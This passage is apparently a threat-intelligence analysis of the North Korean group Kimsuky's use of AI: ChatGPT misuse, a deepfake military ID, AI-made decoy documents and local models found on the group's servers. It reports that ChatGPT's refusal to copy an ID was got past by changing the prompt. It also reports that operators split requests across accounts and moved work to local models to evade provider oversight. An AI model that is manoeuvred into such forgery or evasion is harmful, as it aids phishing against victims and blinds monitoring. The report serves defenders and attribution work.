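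OpenAI described the two groups' requests together, so outsiders cannot tell which came from Kimsuky. The operators asked for help with code, including a program for guessing the passwords of Windows computers that accept remote logins. They also researched open-source tools for controlling other people's computers and asked for phishing messages, some aimed at cryptocurrency investors. OpenAI sorted the requests using categories Microsoft had proposed in 2024. Microsoft had not applied two of these, developing tools and crafting malicious payloads, to any group at the time. Kimsuky may have moved on from basic scripts, or the requests in those two categories may have come from the other group.

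OpenAI wrote that the models' answers "either did not offer any novel capability or were refusals to respond". The models therefore refused some requests from at least one of the two groups, but OpenAI did not say how often.

While asking for help with code for Macs, one operator also revealed web addresses used in an attack. The addresses hosted programs that were apparently unknown to security companies. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several companies' products now detect the programs. In its full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI presents this as an example of what AI companies can contribute by sharing what they see.

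Eight months later, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) described another set of banned accounts, whose operators wrote mainly in Korean. They worked on malware, scripts to extract saved browser passwords, and Korean phishing emails posing as messages from government offices or financial companies. Each account seemed to be used for one task, such as setting up a private network or converting a browser extension from Chrome to Safari. Many of these requests could have come from an ordinary programmer, and dividing them among accounts may have made each account look less suspicious.

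This case has only an indirect link to Kimsuky. OpenAI noted an overlap with a report by the security company Trellix on spear phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions. The attackers in that campaign used XenoRAT, a remote-control program, and ran part of their operation through GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The operators' language, themes and working hours also fitted North Korea. But OpenAI wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution" and did not name Kimsuky. XenoRAT is one of Kimsuky's tools, according to Securelist's *Kimsuky targets organizations with PebbleDash-based tools*, a May 2026 analysis on Kaspersky's research site. It is also open-source, so other attackers can use it.

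OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware Trellix described, or that they had given the operators abilities "beyond what is already publicly available". If both 2025 attributions are right, Kimsuky was using ChatGPT again within a year of the first disclosure, and OpenAI had to remove it at least twice more. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, but this evidently did not stop operators who could connect from elsewhere.

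There is no comparable public evidence that Kimsuky used Google's models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) names two other North Korean groups as Gemini users, but not Kimsuky.

### A forged military ID

*AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025), by the South Korean security company Genians, describes a phishing email that the company detected on 17 July 2025. The email seemed to come from a South Korean defence institution and asked the recipient to review a draft ID card for military employees. It linked to a compressed file with the recipient's real name in its title. The file contained a shortcut disguised as the draft. Opening the shortcut downloaded a picture of an ID card and a malicious script.

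The picture file's metadata pointed to ChatGPT, and a detection service gave a 98% probability that the picture was a deepfake. The metadata is better evidence of ChatGPT's use because the detector's score doesn't indicate which tool made the picture. An attacker could forge the metadata but would have little reason to.

ChatGPT normally refuses to copy a government ID. Lee (2025) reported in *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* that it refused Genians' researchers in their own test until they changed the prompt. The attackers presumably did something similar.

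Genians attributed the attack to Kimsuky because its code matched that of earlier attacks. The malware was the same as in a June campaign that the company had already attributed to the group, and the script contained the same odd labels as one from a February attack, in which the sender posed as a research institute on Korean unification. Shared code is better evidence than shared targets, but the attribution depends on Genians having been right about the earlier attacks.

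The company has also changed its wording. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Forged Military IDs Used in North Korean Phishing Attack* quotes a sentence from the original report about "the Kimsuky group's application of deepfake technology". The later English version of that sentence refers to a "state-sponsored threat group" instead, and the report doesn't explain the change. A press release from Genians (2025) still links the attackers to Kimsuky.

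Genians saw the case as a sign that attackers can now stage more sophisticated attacks around a target's real work. But the picture probably added little to the attack. According to the company, victims saw it only after they opened the shortcut, so it could not have persuaded them to do so, though it may have kept them from becoming suspicious afterwards. Lee reported that it was unclear how many victims the attackers had breached.

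### Signs of AI in Kimsuky's malware

When Microsoft reviewed hackers' use of AI in March 2026, its only example from Kimsuky was still the group's questions about Follina, the Windows flaw from the 2024 disclosure. Its newer North Korean examples showed more extensive use of AI by Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, Microsoft's names for activity by North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Jasper Sleet used AI to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents and to keep up with colleagues' messages. Coral Sleet used AI coding tools to write malware and build fake company websites. Microsoft concluded that AI mostly speeds up such work, while people still choose the targets and decide when to attack.

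Securelist found signs of AI in HelloDoor, one of Kimsuky's own backdoors, which dates from August 2025. A backdoor is a program that gives attackers hidden access to a computer. HelloDoor's debugging messages contain emojis, which language models often add to code. Microsoft also noticed emojis in Coral Sleet's malware. But some of HelloDoor's messages have mistakes such as "decrytion failed", so a person probably wrote or edited part of the text.

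HelloDoor is written in Rust, a programming language that Kimsuky rarely uses. A model could plausibly help most with an unfamiliar language, but Securelist describes HelloDoor as a simple program with few functions, probably at an early stage of development. Securelist has medium-high confidence that groups affiliated with Kimsuky use this family of malware. It also links the family to Ruby Sleet, which Microsoft tracks separately from Emerald Sleet, so HelloDoor's programmers may not be the people whose accounts OpenAI closed in 2024.

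Securelist concluded that many groups "stick with the tools and strategies they have used for years" and that a fully automated attack is hard to set up.

### Local models

The most detailed evidence of Kimsuky's interest in AI comes from its own servers. In August 2026 Genians published findings from months of tracking the computers that the group used to control infected machines. Kimsuky's operators had also been using these computers to develop malware, manage stolen data and study AI. The logs showed three programs for running local models:

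- **Ollama** downloads models and runs them. The logs listed key files that the program creates when it first starts, so somebody had run it and not merely downloaded it.
- **GPT4All** also runs models, and can answer questions about a user's own documents. The logs listed a database that the program creates when somebody sets up this feature.
- **Msty** manages local and hosted models in one window. The logs listed its installed files, including a component for local models.

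The document feature uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then passes them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. This could be very useful to a group that steals whole mailboxes. Instead of reading thousands of emails, an operator could ask which of a victim's contacts work on sanctions. The phishing experiments did not test this kind of benefit.

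Genians calls the database direct evidence that the operators tried to connect documents to a model. Genians does not identify the documents and mentions the use of stolen ones only as a possibility.

The operators had also collected components for building AI into their own programs, speech recognition software that could transcribe stolen recordings, and Korean tutorials on these subjects. But Genians found no sign that they had trained a model, which would have required large datasets and left files behind. It judged that they were "researching and acquiring the knowledge" needed to add existing AI to their attacks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) overstates the findings in its headline, since the logs showed other people's programs, components and tutorials, but no finished tool of Kimsuky's own.

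The operators also still used hosted models. One of them typed a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, then translated it with Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT. Genians suggests the operator may have done this because English questions get better technical answers. Other records contain questions about where to find Bitcoin users and how hackers attack with malicious documents. The question about documents is surprisingly basic for a group that has sent them for years, so this operator may have been junior.

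Kimsuky has good reasons to use both local and hosted models. A local model keeps stolen documents and attack plans away from outside companies. The best hosted models are generally more capable than anything that runs on an ordinary computer, and a question about Windows settings reveals little to the company hosting the model.

The attribution is stronger than in the other reports from this period because Genians could see the operators at work. The operators used North Korean spellings and kept them even when correcting their typing. The logs listed a North Korean tablet brand as the manufacturer of one computer, although Genians concedes that this alone proves little. These clues point to North Korea in general, but the link to Kimsuky comes mainly from the attack methods, including a way of disguising files that matched a campaign attributed to the group in 2024.

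### Decoy documents in bulk

Kimsuky used to take many of its decoy documents from earlier victims. Since the start of 2026, Genians has repeatedly seen decoys that it believes the group made with AI. Its first examples were suggestive but not conclusive. Two English documents from March, for instance, had creation dates two weeks apart but times of day only about 40 seconds apart, around five in the morning. That looks like a scheduled script, which need not involve AI.

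Better evidence followed within weeks. Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* examines 13 malicious shortcuts collected between 11 and 19 August 2026 and the decoys stored on GitHub for use with them. Of the 29 decoy files, 11 were different documents and the other 18 were renamed copies.

| Made with | Documents | Created (2026) | Signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| opencode | 4 PDFs | In the same second on 16 August | Tool named in the files; unfilled placeholders |
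| A web browser controlled by a script | 4 PDFs | Within about 18 minutes on 10 August | Near-identical sentences with the topic changed |
| Microsoft Excel | 2 spreadsheets | Within about two minutes on 18 August | None reported |
| Adobe Illustrator | 1 PDF | 3 April | None reported |

Opencode is an AI coding agent, which writes code and creates files from instructions in ordinary language. Its name in the four PDFs is strong evidence that Kimsuky used it to make them. The text also supports this, since one document offered companies loans of up to 100 million won at 2.0% interest with the word "(placeholder)" still beside the terms. The model had apparently marked missing details, and nobody had filled them in. The evidence for the four browser-made PDFs is weaker, because ordinary office software can also fill a template and save the result through a browser.

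Genians concluded that AI had helped the group produce more varied decoys faster. The documents dealt with insurance premiums, interest payments and shop management, and seemed to be meant for staff at banks and other companies rather than the policy experts Kimsuky usually targets. A model could help operators imitate paperwork they know little about. There is no evidence that the decoys made the attacks more successful. Three of the 13 shortcuts displayed only an error message because their makers had left out a step, but the malware still ran.

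The attribution again depends on Genians' earlier work. The shortcuts had the same false file description as those in the company's previous report and hid their instructions in the same way. This is good evidence that the same people made both sets, but it does not independently confirm that those people belong to Kimsuky. Genians also does not identify the model that opencode used, so it is unclear whether any AI provider could have noticed the requests.

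### What providers lose and what defenders can still see

If Kimsuky moves sensitive work to local models, providers will lose the kind of evidence that OpenAI used in February 2025. OpenAI found the hidden malware only because an operator had entered the code into ChatGPT. If the operator had used Ollama instead, OpenAI would have had no addresses to pass on, even with a tip from a partner.

A separate case in OpenAI's February 2025 report shows how little a provider can see of a project that only partly uses its service. Users probably from China asked ChatGPT to correct code for a social media surveillance tool. According to the code, the tool ran on a Meta model through Ollama. OpenAI could read the code but had no "visibility into whether, how or where" anyone had used it.

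Local models leave their traces on the attacker's computers. Genians could describe Kimsuky's experiments only because the group ran them on servers whose logs the company managed to study. A more careful group would keep its AI work on a separate machine, so investigators can't count on getting such logs the way a provider can count on having its own.

Victims' computers are a more dependable source of evidence. An attacker can write a decoy with any model, but the malware still has to run and communicate. Genians therefore recommends judging files by what they do and not by how well their text reads. The signs it describes include:

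- a shortcut inside a compressed file, disguised as a document
- a shortcut that starts PowerShell with unusually long instructions
- scripts that run unseen while an ordinary document opens
- a new scheduled task that repeats every few minutes under a name resembling familiar software
- repeated connections to GitHub from a computer whose user has no need for it

Genians has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells software that looks for these signs. It promotes the software in all three of its reports, and in its press release it credits the software with a "central role" in analysing the fake ID case. The advice is still reasonable, since none of these signs depends on who or what wrote the decoy.

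Kimsuky is also trying to make the signs harder to find. One of the August samples shut down if it detected analysts' tools, according to Genians, and another fetched its instructions from a second website, probably in case somebody blocked GitHub. Securelist describes attacks in which the group used a feature of Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft program for writing software, for remote access instead of its own malware. The feature sends its traffic through Microsoft's servers.

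None of these signs appears when Kimsuky wants only an expert's opinion. If the operators used a local model to write a fake interview request, neither an AI company nor the expert's security software would have anything to detect.
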